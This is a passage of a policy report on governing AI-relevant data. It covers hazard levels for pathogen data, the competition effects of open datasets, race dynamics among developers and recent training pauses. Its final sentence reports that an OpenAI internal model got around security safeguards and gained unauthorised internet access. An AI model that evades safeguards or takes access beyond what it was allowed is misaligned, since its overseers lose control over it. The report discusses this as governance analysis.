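Under their plan, a laboratory's lead researcher would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would review a few of the more concerning kinds of experiment. A researcher who disagreed could appeal to an independent body, as people already can with some Environmental Protection Agency decisions.

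The design responds to faults in earlier US rules. NIH has often regulated research it also funds and left much of the enforcement to committees at the institutions doing the work. Its biosafety guidelines bind only institutions that accept its grants. The proposed rules would cover every laboratory, including those funded entirely with private money. Because a secured environment would be too expensive for a small laboratory to build, Congress would pay for a shared one, and user fees would help cover its running costs.

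The rules do not exist yet. Bloomfield, Berke and their co-authors criticise US policy for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, since two committees can answer that differently. Yet they use the same phrase to define every level above BDL-0, and say that the Board would have to replace it with lists of viral families, types of data and quantities. They also do not specify how many days a review may take.

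### What governments and funders have done

In the United States, Congress has so far concentrated on making biological data easier to use. The *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), a House bill introduced in March by one Democrat and one Republican, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for making federally funded datasets suitable for AI training. The institute would also set up cybersecurity frameworks and a public database where agencies could publish the results. The White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on large collections of scientific data.

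Judd warns that pooling data could let someone combine records that are harmless on their own and reconstruct sensitive characteristics of a pathogen. The memo proposes that the Department of Energy run a pilot in which agencies keep their own datasets but share one system for verifying users. Most data would be open, and access to a small hazardous part would be restricted. In 2025 a national commission recommended a single access point for federal biological data, but as of May 2026 Congress had not passed a law to create it.

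On 20 July 2026 the White House science office approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), published by ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. The policy replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), it ends federal support for domestic research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and for certain research abroad. This may prevent some BDL-4 data from being created, since that category covers variants with enhanced traits. It does less to limit BDL-3 data, which laboratories can collect by measuring natural strains.

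A month after the policy appeared, Guerra told Axios that biological data were still "freely out there and open". RAND's report recommended nine measures, including tiered access to the datasets most vulnerable to misuse. In September, Bettelheim and Owens described federal review of AI models as voluntary consultations with the companies.

The gap in coverage that Bloomfield and colleagues want to close has reappeared in a related policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that new federal rules require checks on synthetic DNA orders only for researchers with federal funding. NTI says Congress could extend the rules to everyone using text that already exists.

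Funders could act without waiting for a law. NIH wrote the first rules on human research subjects for its own hospital, and helped write the early guidelines on genetic engineering, before legislatures became involved. Research funders and governments already pay for large biological datasets. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* (2026) gives several examples, including a knowledge base that the vaccine coalition CEPI supports to prepare for unknown future diseases. A funder could make a hazard classification a condition of each such grant. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* says that nobody is doing the experiments to confirm that data controls would gain time, or building the institutions to apply them. The matched experiments on protein models now make the first claim a little too strong, but the second still seems fair.

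### Sorting an imaginary release

Suppose a university consortium plans to publish a collection for training scientific AI models. It contains 10 trillion tokens of web text, 50 million protein sequences from across the tree of life, and 100,000 new measurements of how proteins from various pathogens behave. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the share of viral sequences, which follows the dataset Maiwald and colleagues used.

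The web text is BDL-0. It is neither new nor laboratory data, though the consortium may still want to filter it.

About 130,000 of the protein sequences (0.26%) come from viruses that infect complex organisms. The consortium finds that 120,000 of these are copies from public archives. Restricting the copies would inconvenience its own users without keeping the sequences from anyone else, so they stay open. The other 10,000 are new and are assigned to BDL-1.

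The measurements need more careful sorting, because their level depends on which organism each describes and whether the protein comes from a natural strain.

| Part of the release | Amount | Level | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 10 trillion tokens | BDL-0 | Anyone |
| Protein sequences that are non-viral, from viruses of simple organisms, or already public | 49,990,000 | BDL-0 or outside the scheme | Anyone |
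| New sequences from viruses that infect complex organisms | 10,000 | BDL-1 | Registered users, with logs and download limits |
| Measurements on bacteria | 60,000 | BDL-0 as written | Anyone, after a separate review |
| Measurements on viruses from families likely to cause animal pandemics | 25,000 | BDL-2 | Users with accredited identities |
| Measurements on viruses from families likely to infect humans | 14,000 | BDL-3 | Approved projects, inside a trusted research environment |
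| Measurements on variants with enhanced traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | 1,000 | BDL-4 | Pre-screened users, inside a trusted research environment |

The consortium restricts 50,000 records, or 0.1% of the biological part, and publishes the rest. Counting records understates the loss to science, because the restricted measurements probably took the most work and may be the most useful to vaccine researchers. Those researchers can still apply for access.

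The row for bacteria shows a gap in the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues write about pathogens, but every level above BDL-0 describes viruses, so a literal reading leaves all data on bacteria and toxins open. They call their examples preliminary. A steward who holds data on bacteria or toxins should ask a biosecurity specialist before relying on the label.

The consortium also has to separate records that it would normally publish together. A viral sequence alone may be BDL-1, while the same sequence with a measurement of what it does may be BDL-3. The consortium could publish the sequence under the lighter controls and keep the measurement in the secured environment. A model trained on the whole collection needs the controls required for its most hazardous data, so the consortium can't release it openly even if 99.9% of its biological training data were open.

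Ideally, the consortium would have sorted the measurements by hazard before making them, because by the time the dataset is ready to publish, students and collaborators may have copies on their laptops.

### Sharing data during an outbreak

Scientists most need open data on a virus when it is spreading. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the field, cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics.

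A blog post by a University of Virginia academic, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new virus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it entered cells. Vaccine developers were using the data to choose candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The post suggests many of these functional studies could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

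Bloomfield and colleagues reply that governments should lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, and suggest that expert panels could make such exceptions. But in January 2020, a panel would have had to meet and decide before anyone knew how significant the outbreak would be. The post argues that an exception has to work without such deliberation.

An automatic rule could end restrictions on a pathogen's data as soon as a health authority reports that it is newly spreading among people, and the Board could restore them for later data. However, records opened during a false alarm would stay public. A more cautious rule would open the genome sequences at once and give vaccine and test developers immediate access to the functional data through accounts they had set up in advance. Without some such rule, the outbreak exception is the weakest part of the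 proposal.

### Whether models can learn from what stays open

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels rest on the assumption that a model needs data closely related to an ability in order to gain it. They also note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will replicate. If large models can work out the effects of a mutation from enough open sequences, restricting access to the functional data will achieve little, and the levels will need revision.

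The National Academies committee was more sceptical, arguing that nobody can identify in advance which records to remove to block a dangerous prediction while preserving related useful predictions. A model that can't predict which changes make a virus more harmful may also be unable to predict whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The committee thought the main alternative, excluding large amounts of data, would hinder research and be impractical.

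The matched experiments on protein models partly address this concern, since narrow filters mainly affected performance on the viral families they removed. But those models were fairly small and learned from sequences, so the results can't show what larger models will infer about function. The committee is still right that useful and harmful predictions often depend on the same records. That is a better argument against deleting records than against controlling access to them, because vaccine researchers could still train models on controlled records in a secured environment.

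As models improve, stewards can test whether restricting part of a dataset still limits what a model trained without it can predict. They could train one model on the open part alone and another on the whole dataset inside the secured environment, then compare their predictions. If the first model predicts nearly as well, the restriction slows researchers down and protects very little.

### Countries that do not follow

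A US rule would not stop a laboratory elsewhere from publishing the same kind of measurement, and a single open copy would make the data available to anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

Pannu and Bloomfield's interim answer, in the podcast interview *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, is that most of the high-level data comes from the United States. If they are right, American rules would cover most of the problem at first and could serve as a model for other countries. But the American share could fall, particularly if the July policy leads some researchers to move their work abroad.

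They also cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that countries can agree on how to handle biological data. That agreement was to share data, which benefited every participant immediately. Under an agreement to restrict data, each country would give up some convenience for a benefit that depends on other countries doing the same, although no government gains from making pandemic viruses easier to design. Partial adoption would still delay the spread of the data, giving vaccine developers and those who screen DNA orders more time.

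### Slow and arbitrary committees

Scientists have good reason to distrust access committees. NIH's database of human genetic studies, dbGaP, required a fresh review of every request, even when two came from the same investigator. Only federal employees decided who got access, which the National Academies committee says researchers received badly. Some reviews took months, and scientists complained that decisions seemed arbitrary or aimed at lines of research the reviewers disliked. Applicants had little or no chance to appeal.

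The deadlines and appeals in the Pathogen Data Board plan are meant to prevent a repeat. *All of Us* offers another remedy by approving people instead of requests. A researcher whose institution has signed an agreement takes a course, passes an exam and accepts a code of conduct. She can then start new projects without asking a committee, as long as she publishes a description of each one. By December 2024 the programme had agreements with 1,038 institutions. The approach would suit BDL-1 and BDL-2, where the main concern is who the user is. BDL-3 requires approval of the particular use, so a committee would still have to read those applications.

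Controlled access can support a great deal of research when it works well. Judd reports that scientists have published more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers using UK Biobank's records on 500,000 people, all under a single access system. However, a small laboratory with one hazardous dataset has no dedicated organisation to run such a system, as UK Biobank does, and its staff have little to gain from the extra work. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by a Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, says that universities have only recently learned to reward researchers for releasing open software, and that most committees would give little credit for a managed release. The post is about AI tools, but the same problem applies to datasets. Unless funders pay for hosting and universities give credit for managed releases, many researchers will probably either publish everything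 or keep the data to themselves.

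## Estimating what open data does for competition

A public dataset helps competition most when developers want to train their own models, can't afford to build equivalent data, and can find customers without matching the largest companies. Developers of specialised or minority-language models often meet these conditions. Companies trying to challenge ChatGPT mostly don't, because limited computing power and access to users hold them back more than a shortage of text.

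### How data can keep rivals out

Preparing a training dataset is mainly a fixed cost. A developer pays it before having any customers, and it is the same whether the model later serves a thousand people or a hundred million. Large firms can spread this cost over more users. If someone publishes a good dataset, many developers can use it without repeating the collection and cleaning, so each needs fewer customers to break even.

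Some data are hard for a newcomer to get at any price. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence (2024), gave the example of YouTube, a major source of training data for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, adds that Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos violates its terms of service. The regulator also cited Google's agreement to pay $60 million a year for data from the discussion site Reddit. It warned that exclusive contracts, or payments too large for rivals to match, could break competition law.

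More websites are also blocking crawlers. In about mid-2024 ODI, a British institute that studies data policy, reported that nearly 14% of the most popular websites blocked Common Crawl's software. It argued that this favours large organisations, which already have stockpiles of older pages and can afford licences and lawsuits. But Common Crawl's archive is public, so a newcomer can still use most of what the software saved before it was blocked. The newcomer lacks recent text from those sites, and that disadvantage grows every year.

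### What competition authorities have found

Competition authorities agree that control of data could shut out rivals, but they have mostly described this risk without measuring its effect. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, lists exclusive access to high-quality data among the main risks because it can leave new entrants less able to train competitive models. Yet the OECD also found a lively market. The number of developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% over the same period.

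*Agents d’IA* (Autorité de la concurrence, July 2026) is the French competition regulator's opinion on AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to the regulator, companies that also run other digital services have proprietary data and records of how people use their products, which competitors cannot reasonably reproduce. The regulator considers this less of an obstacle for specialised agents.

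The earlier findings are similar. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2023 that data might be a barrier to competition, and its staff returned to the large platforms' data advantages in a 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Portugal's competition regulator, the AdC, examined data specifically in September 2024. According to *AdC identifies a series of competitive issues in data access*, a summary by the law firm Morais Leitão, the regulator warned about exclusive agreements and saw only a limited role for synthetic data.

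In 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority adopted the principle that developers should have access to data, compute, expertise and capital without undue restriction. In 2024 it was more worried about ownership and partnerships, and warned that six companies controlled the sector through more than 90 partnerships and investments (ITPro, *UK competition watchdog says it has “very real concerns” over big tech*).

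A public dataset addresses only some of these concerns. It can replace text that a developer would otherwise have to license or crawl, but not the records a company collects from its own users, which grow as the product does.

### The case that data are not a barrier

In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar (2026), from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, reject the regulators' premise and argue that training data are a capital cost like any other. They count an entry cost as a barrier only if consumers would be better off with the intervention meant to remove it. They note that developers can buy data, crawl the web, generate synthetic text or use open datasets, and that investors have given independent developers hundreds of millions of dollars to do so. By November 2024, 17 laboratories had produced models better than GPT-4,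 which had been well ahead of its rivals a year earlier.

Radsch replies that this kind of analysis treats data as a single input, when companies gain their advantage by combining several kinds. A search company can train on the web, license news articles, watch how people use its product and feed what it learns into the next model. Abbott and Marar also say that anyone can scrape public posts on Facebook and Instagram. That may be technically possible, but Radsch says platforms increasingly forbid it, and a small company is less able to risk a lawsuit.

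The growth in the number of developers supports Abbott and Marar's conclusion about general web text. But open datasets are part of the supply they describe, so their conclusion depends partly on people continuing to publish such datasets. They argue mainly against laws that would force companies to share data or would ban certain mergers in advance, and a charity that voluntarily releases a dataset imposes no such burdens on anyone.

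### Estimating the saving

The first step in the estimate is to identify which developers would train on the dataset. For general text, this excludes most small companies, which would do better to adapt an open-weight model. The French regulator found in 2024 that publishing a model's parameters helps firms that adapt or run models, but does little or nothing for firms that want to train a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). Those firms need data and code, so public datasets are useful to them.

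Without the new dataset, each of these developers has two options. It can train on the best data already public and pay for more compute, or it can build an equivalent dataset itself. It will choose the cheaper option, so the release saves it the smaller of two amounts:

saving = the lesser of B and C − C/k

Here C is the compute bill using existing public data, k is the new dataset's compute multiplier, and B is the cost of building an equivalent. Adding the two amounts would count the same benefit twice.

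The table assumes a multiplier of 2 for everyone and an invented figure of $5 million for B. The smallest compute bill is the earlier estimate for Comma.

| Compute bill with existing data | Compute the new dataset saves | Actual saving from the release | Saving as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $280,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 | 50% |
| $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | 25% |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $5 million | 0.5% |

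The largest developer would have built the dataset anyway, since it would spend $5 million to save $500 million. If it has already built it, the release saves it no money.

The steward can then compare the saving with the whole cost of entering the market, including staff, post-training, running the model and finding customers. If the middle developer needs $60 million to enter, the release reduces that by about 8%, to $55 million. The new entrants are the firms that expect to earn enough to cover $55 million but not $60 million. There may be very few of them, even when the compute multiplier is large.

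### Whether the largest firms gain most

The main objection to the competition case is the "paradox of open", the worry that the largest companies benefit most from free resources. Open Future's *Openness, Power, and the Paradox of Open Data in the Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows that the European Commission has taken up this argument. In a legislative proposal, the Commission says that start-ups struggle to reuse public-sector data, while a few very large companies have gained considerable economic power by accumulating data and the technology to profit from it.

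Defenders of open data reply that the largest companies already have equivalent data, so outsiders gain more from its release. Under the formula, each side seems to be right about some datasets. For filtered web text, B is modest, which limits what the largest developers save. For a national archive that nobody else can scan, or laboratory measurements that nobody else can repeat, B is so large that every developer in the table saves half its compute bill, which for the largest is $500 million. The largest firm can also sell its better model to far more people.

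The formula treats all developers as equally able to use the data. This probably understates the advantage of large developers when a dataset is huge or badly organised, because a small team may not be able to process it at all. Stewards can reduce this advantage by publishing a cleaned version, smaller samples and a tested training recipe alongside the full collection.

### What limits a developer next

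Once a developer has good data, it usually runs short of compute. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) calls compute the most significant bottleneck, which is consistent with compute accounting for the dominant share of performance at the frontier. The OECD cites estimates that three companies had 74% of the cloud market in 2023 and that Nvidia had 90% of the market for the processors most developers use.

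Skilled staff are also scarce. The French regulator noted in 2024 that developers need practical experience they can get only by working with models, and that the largest companies attract many of the people who have it.

Many developers that get past these limits still struggle to reach users. Abbott and Marar's chatbot figures illustrate this, although they use them to make a different point. More than a year after 17 laboratories had beaten GPT-4, ChatGPT still had 61.3% of the market, and Microsoft's Copilot, which also uses OpenAI's models, had 12.6%. OpenAI kept improving its models during that time, so its share doesn't prove that quality is unimportant. But capable models had spread among developers much more widely than customers had. According to the French regulator's 2026 opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the market for agents.

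The regulator found that expanding in this market is harder than entering it. Established companies can build an agent into a phone, browser or office program that people already use. Running agents also costs far more in total than training, and the cost rises with use. Better data can reduce running costs if it lets a small model match a larger one, but it won't get a company's agent pre-installed on phones.

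Open data is therefore likely to help competition most in markets where customers choose a supplier for a particular task. For example, a hospital buying software to read medical notes may care more about accuracy in its own language than about whether its staff have heard of the company.

### Keeping the gain with smaller developers

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a national data trust that would collect web data and human feedback on behalf of the public. Commercial developers would pay the trust a percentage of the revenue from their models, and the money would support artists and others whose work the models depend on. A newcomer's data costs would then rise with its sales instead of being fixed. The trust would need a way to check that developers who joined had used only its data.

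The trust offers more influence over safety than ordinary licensing does. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could demand audits and require developers to offer models only through a controlled online service. Their concern was low-quality content, but the same contract could require tests for dangerous abilities. But developers can crawl the web themselves or download FineWeb, so a trust founded now would have real bargaining power only over data that are not yet public. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the trust would need strong political support, and that synthetic data could make it less necessary.

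Even then, guywj explains in *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, the trust would lose much of its leverage when training ended, because a developer that has trained on a fixed dataset no longer needs its owner. The owner keeps more control if the data go out of date and the developer has to come back. Ukraine, for example, lets American partners train on millions of drone combat videos without taking copies away. A steward that wants audits should therefore require them in the contract before training starts, and keep the data on its own machines where it can.

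Another option is to charge large companies more. Under current EU rules, most public-sector data are free to reuse, though public bodies can charge for certain costs of providing them. The proposed Digital Omnibus would let them also charge very large companies for the cost of producing the data, plus "a reasonable return on investment", according to COMMUNIA's *The Digital Omnibus and open data* (2025). The measure is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package on 21 October, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Parliament should settle its position in February.

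Large companies can easily avoid higher fees if everyone else gets the data for free under an open licence. Felix Reda (2025) points out in the mailing-list thread *Non-CRA* that a large company could copy the data from somebody else. COMMUNIA's *Draft Digital Omnibus report* (2026) therefore recommends charging for services such as bulk downloads while keeping the same open licence for everyone. A large company might pay for a fast and reliable feed even if older copies were free elsewhere.

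Fees do little for safety. They apply to companies that regulators already know, while an unknown group with a small budget still downloads the data for free. Requiring accounts for bulk downloads would help more and work just as well without a fee.

Share-alike licences require people who adapt a work to release the result on the same terms. Reda suggests that public bodies could offer data to everyone on these terms and sell a separate licence to large companies that want to avoid the requirement. This would favour developers willing to work openly, but the law is unclear on whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data. If it does, the licence could push developers to publish their models' parameters. That would be harmless for models trained on most web text, but a serious mistake for models trained on hazardous biological data, because nobody can withdraw parameters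 once they are published.

Shorter exclusive digitisation contracts would help competition while adding almost no safety risk, because old novels and newspapers rarely contain anything that would help someone build a weapon. COMMUNIA cites an estimate that 2 million public-domain books are under such contracts. In June 2026 the European Parliament's rapporteurs proposed limiting them to ten years, or five for the very large platforms that EU law designates as gatekeepers. Public bodies could still renew them in some circumstances.

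Offering public computing power along with data helps small developers more than any licence, because it also reduces their largest cost. The French regulator reported in 2024 that researchers could use public supercomputers for free in return for contributing to open science, and it supported admitting private companies for a fee. A university team had already trained a language model, CroissantLLM, on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. The operator of a supercomputer knows who is training what, and can keep sensitive data inside the system. However, it would need to waive the open-science condition for hazardous work, because users would otherwise have to publish their results.

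### The Genesis Mission

The US government is trying a version of this on a large scale. On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme led by the Department of Energy to train AI on federal scientific datasets. The order describes these as the world's largest collection of such datasets (Federal Register, 2025). They include data from NASA and the National Institutes of Health, according to Scientific American. Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* reports that the programme's platform will also provide proprietary and open datasets, and synthetic data generated on the department's computers. Biotechnology is one of six priority areas.

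The programme pools data without making all of it public. PYMNTS reports that universities and companies join through cooperative research agreements, with standard contracts for using data and sharing models. According to MeriTalk, the order requires high standards for vetting users and "uniform and stringent" rules on data access for partners outside government. The platform must also meet federal requirements on classified information, cybersecurity and supply-chain security.

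The programme had 297 projects by 8 October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The same day, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were contributing AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion. The original order set no budget. In November the programme's head, Darío Gil, described his plan for an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

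This combination could help smaller developers more than a free download would, because they need compute as well as data. But the number of projects is a poor measure of competition. Better measures would be how many small firms have the same access as large ones and whether they can move their work to another supplier. The French regulator warned in 2024 that cloud companies were using generous credits to attract AI start-ups and that technical obstacles made it hard to leave. Credits from the largest AI companies could create the same dependence here, even though the government owns much of the data.

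The security terms cover who can enter the system and how well it resists theft, but not what a model trained inside it might be able to do. LawAI, a legal research institute, saw the order as a timely chance to modernise oversight of dual-use research. The Department of Energy could start by sorting biological records by hazard before it pools them, since Judd's warning about combining harmless records applies to a platform designed to link datasets.

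The contracts on sharing models will be harder to write. A company that joins to develop a product will usually want to take the finished model away and sell it. The programme exists to make this possible for models such as one trained on measurements of new battery materials. But if a model is trained on data about how easily viruses spread between people, Bloomfield and colleagues' rules would keep its parameters inside the secured system, and the company could at most offer approved users a supervised service.

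## Judging whether more developers make AI harder to govern

If a public dataset does bring in new competitors, governments have more developers to supervise, and the chance that one of them releases something harmful rises. How much it rises depends on how independently the developers judge the danger and how careless the worst of them is. An industry with only a few developers is also risky, because those companies, and any government that controls them, hold a great deal of power.

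### Why a small industry is easier to supervise

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that frontier development is "relatively legible to the law" because only a few firms do it. Officials can find out who is building what without first creating a large new agency. He expects the ability to build AI to spread quickly to smaller developers, whose practices a government will struggle to see.

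*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats the spread of dangerous capabilities as one of three problems that justify special rules. The other two are that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and that developers can't reliably prevent misuse once a model is in use. The paper proposes registration, reports to regulators and possibly licences, all of which are easier to run when there are few companies. It also warns that a developer can reach state-of-the-art performance through high-quality data, so a regulator who looks only for heavy compute use may miss that developer.

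Thorough inspection takes many skilled people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law requiring every frontier company to give independent evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) supports this on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If each company needed ten such evaluators (an illustrative number), five companies would need 50 and a hundred would need 1,000.

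Agreements also get harder to reach as the number of parties grows. If every developer has to sign and each has an independent 95% chance of signing, the chance that all of them sign is 77% with five developers and 0.6% with a hundred. This exaggerates the difficulty, because real negotiators can offer concessions or go ahead without a holdout. But even a handful of companies may agree only in general terms. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to the newsletter *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will get a "reality check" on how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on a method.

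### The unilateralist's curse

More developers can mean more danger even if all of them are careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) illustrates this with the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy shut the public out of nuclear policy. They worked out the mechanism and published it, so the four governments' restraint no longer kept it secret.

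In the paper's model, each of N actors estimates how much good a release would do and goes ahead only if the estimate is positive. Every estimate contains a random error. If the release is in fact harmful, each actor has some probability p of mistaking it for a good one, and the probability that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each actor's chance of wrongly releasing something harmful, p, is 1%, the chance that at least one does so is 4.9% with five actors and 63% with a hundred. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the harm is as large as a typical error in estimating it, so each actor has a 16% chance of getting it wrong, and four actors bring the total to about 50%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. The winner of an auction often overpays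 for the same reason.

The formula assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same papers and use many of the same safety tests, so their errors are probably correlated. The table keeps p at 1% and shows the chance of at least one harmful release. The middle column assumes errors that follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two developers.

| Actors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
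|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 4.0% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 23% | 1% |

When developers' judgements overlap, a mistake is less likely but more widespread if it happens. For example, if a hundred developers trust the same faulty test, they could all release the same hazard.

Developers also differ in what they can do and how careful they are. If only five of the hundred can build a model capable of causing the harm, N is five. One careless developer can also add more risk than many careful ones. If a hundred developers each have a 0.1% chance of error, the chance that at least one makes an error is 9.5%, while a single developer with a 20% chance poses about twice that risk. A regulator would therefore gain more from finding that developer than from halving the number of careful ones, although a larger group is more likely to include a careless developer.

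Stewards face the same problem when several hold similar data. If four other laboratories have comparable measurements and decided against publishing, a fifth that thinks publication is safe should consider that it may be the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues suggest sharing evidence, voting, or requiring a larger expected benefit before acting alone. If five independent judges each have a 1% chance of error, a majority vote is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. In their example of acting alone, an actor's estimate of the benefit should exceed about half the typical error in such estimates when there are two actors, and the full typical error when there are four.

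Larger groups have sometimes restrained themselves. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, and they kept to the moratorium until the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

Some critics think people apply the curse too widely. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects to treating it as a flaw in every group, including groups of rational agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that fully rational actors would allow for the curse and hold back, but doubt that people can do the necessary calculation. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that past experience does not clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may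 remember the successes better than the failures, and that deference to authority used to hold people back too much.

The historical objection is a good reason not to let a majority veto every unusual release. It is much weaker for data on how to make a virus more transmissible, because one harmful release could outweigh the benefits of many others and nobody could take the data back.

### Why extra competitors may cut corners

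The curse would operate even if every developer stayed as careful as before when others joined. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model how competition might make each of them less careful. Their model has five assumptions:

- There are n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
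- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner. Otherwise there is a disaster, worth 0 to everyone.
- If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 − e. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice, each of the n teams sets its safety level, s, to µ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller. If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

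A team that takes slightly fewer precautions raises its chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger it creates matters only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. With more teams, taking fewer precautions therefore brings the same benefit but adds less expected harm.

Other assumptions can weaken or reverse this result. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with e set to 0.5. When µ is 6, differences in skill are large, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

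| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

In the second row, extra teams make the race safer when skill matters most. Only low-capability teams take risks in that case, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. Lower enmity also reduces the danger, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

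When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8, and a lead of 0.3 gives 0.6. A newcomer far behind both teams doesn't affect the leader's safety. If real companies behave like this, a public dataset makes the race more dangerous mainly by helping the leader's closest rival, which probably already has web data that is just as good.

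The model leaves out that real companies sell competing products for years instead of racing for one prize, and that they can lose customers or lawsuits after an accident. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also describes a way for competition to improve safety. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in it. If he is right, some precautions help a company win, contrary to the model. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also draws rivals into a race towards superintelligence, and that its standards are still far too low. Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, so it can't show which effect is larger.

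### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

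Anthropic postponed one large training run and carried on with its research. The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure for the effect of this delay. According to Lifland, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would lose little during each wait because they could keep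 using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The episode does show that a leading developer can slow part of its work without waiting for its rivals. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, reported in August that OpenAI was also slowing development over security and alignment concerns. Lotz reports a further case in September, when OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

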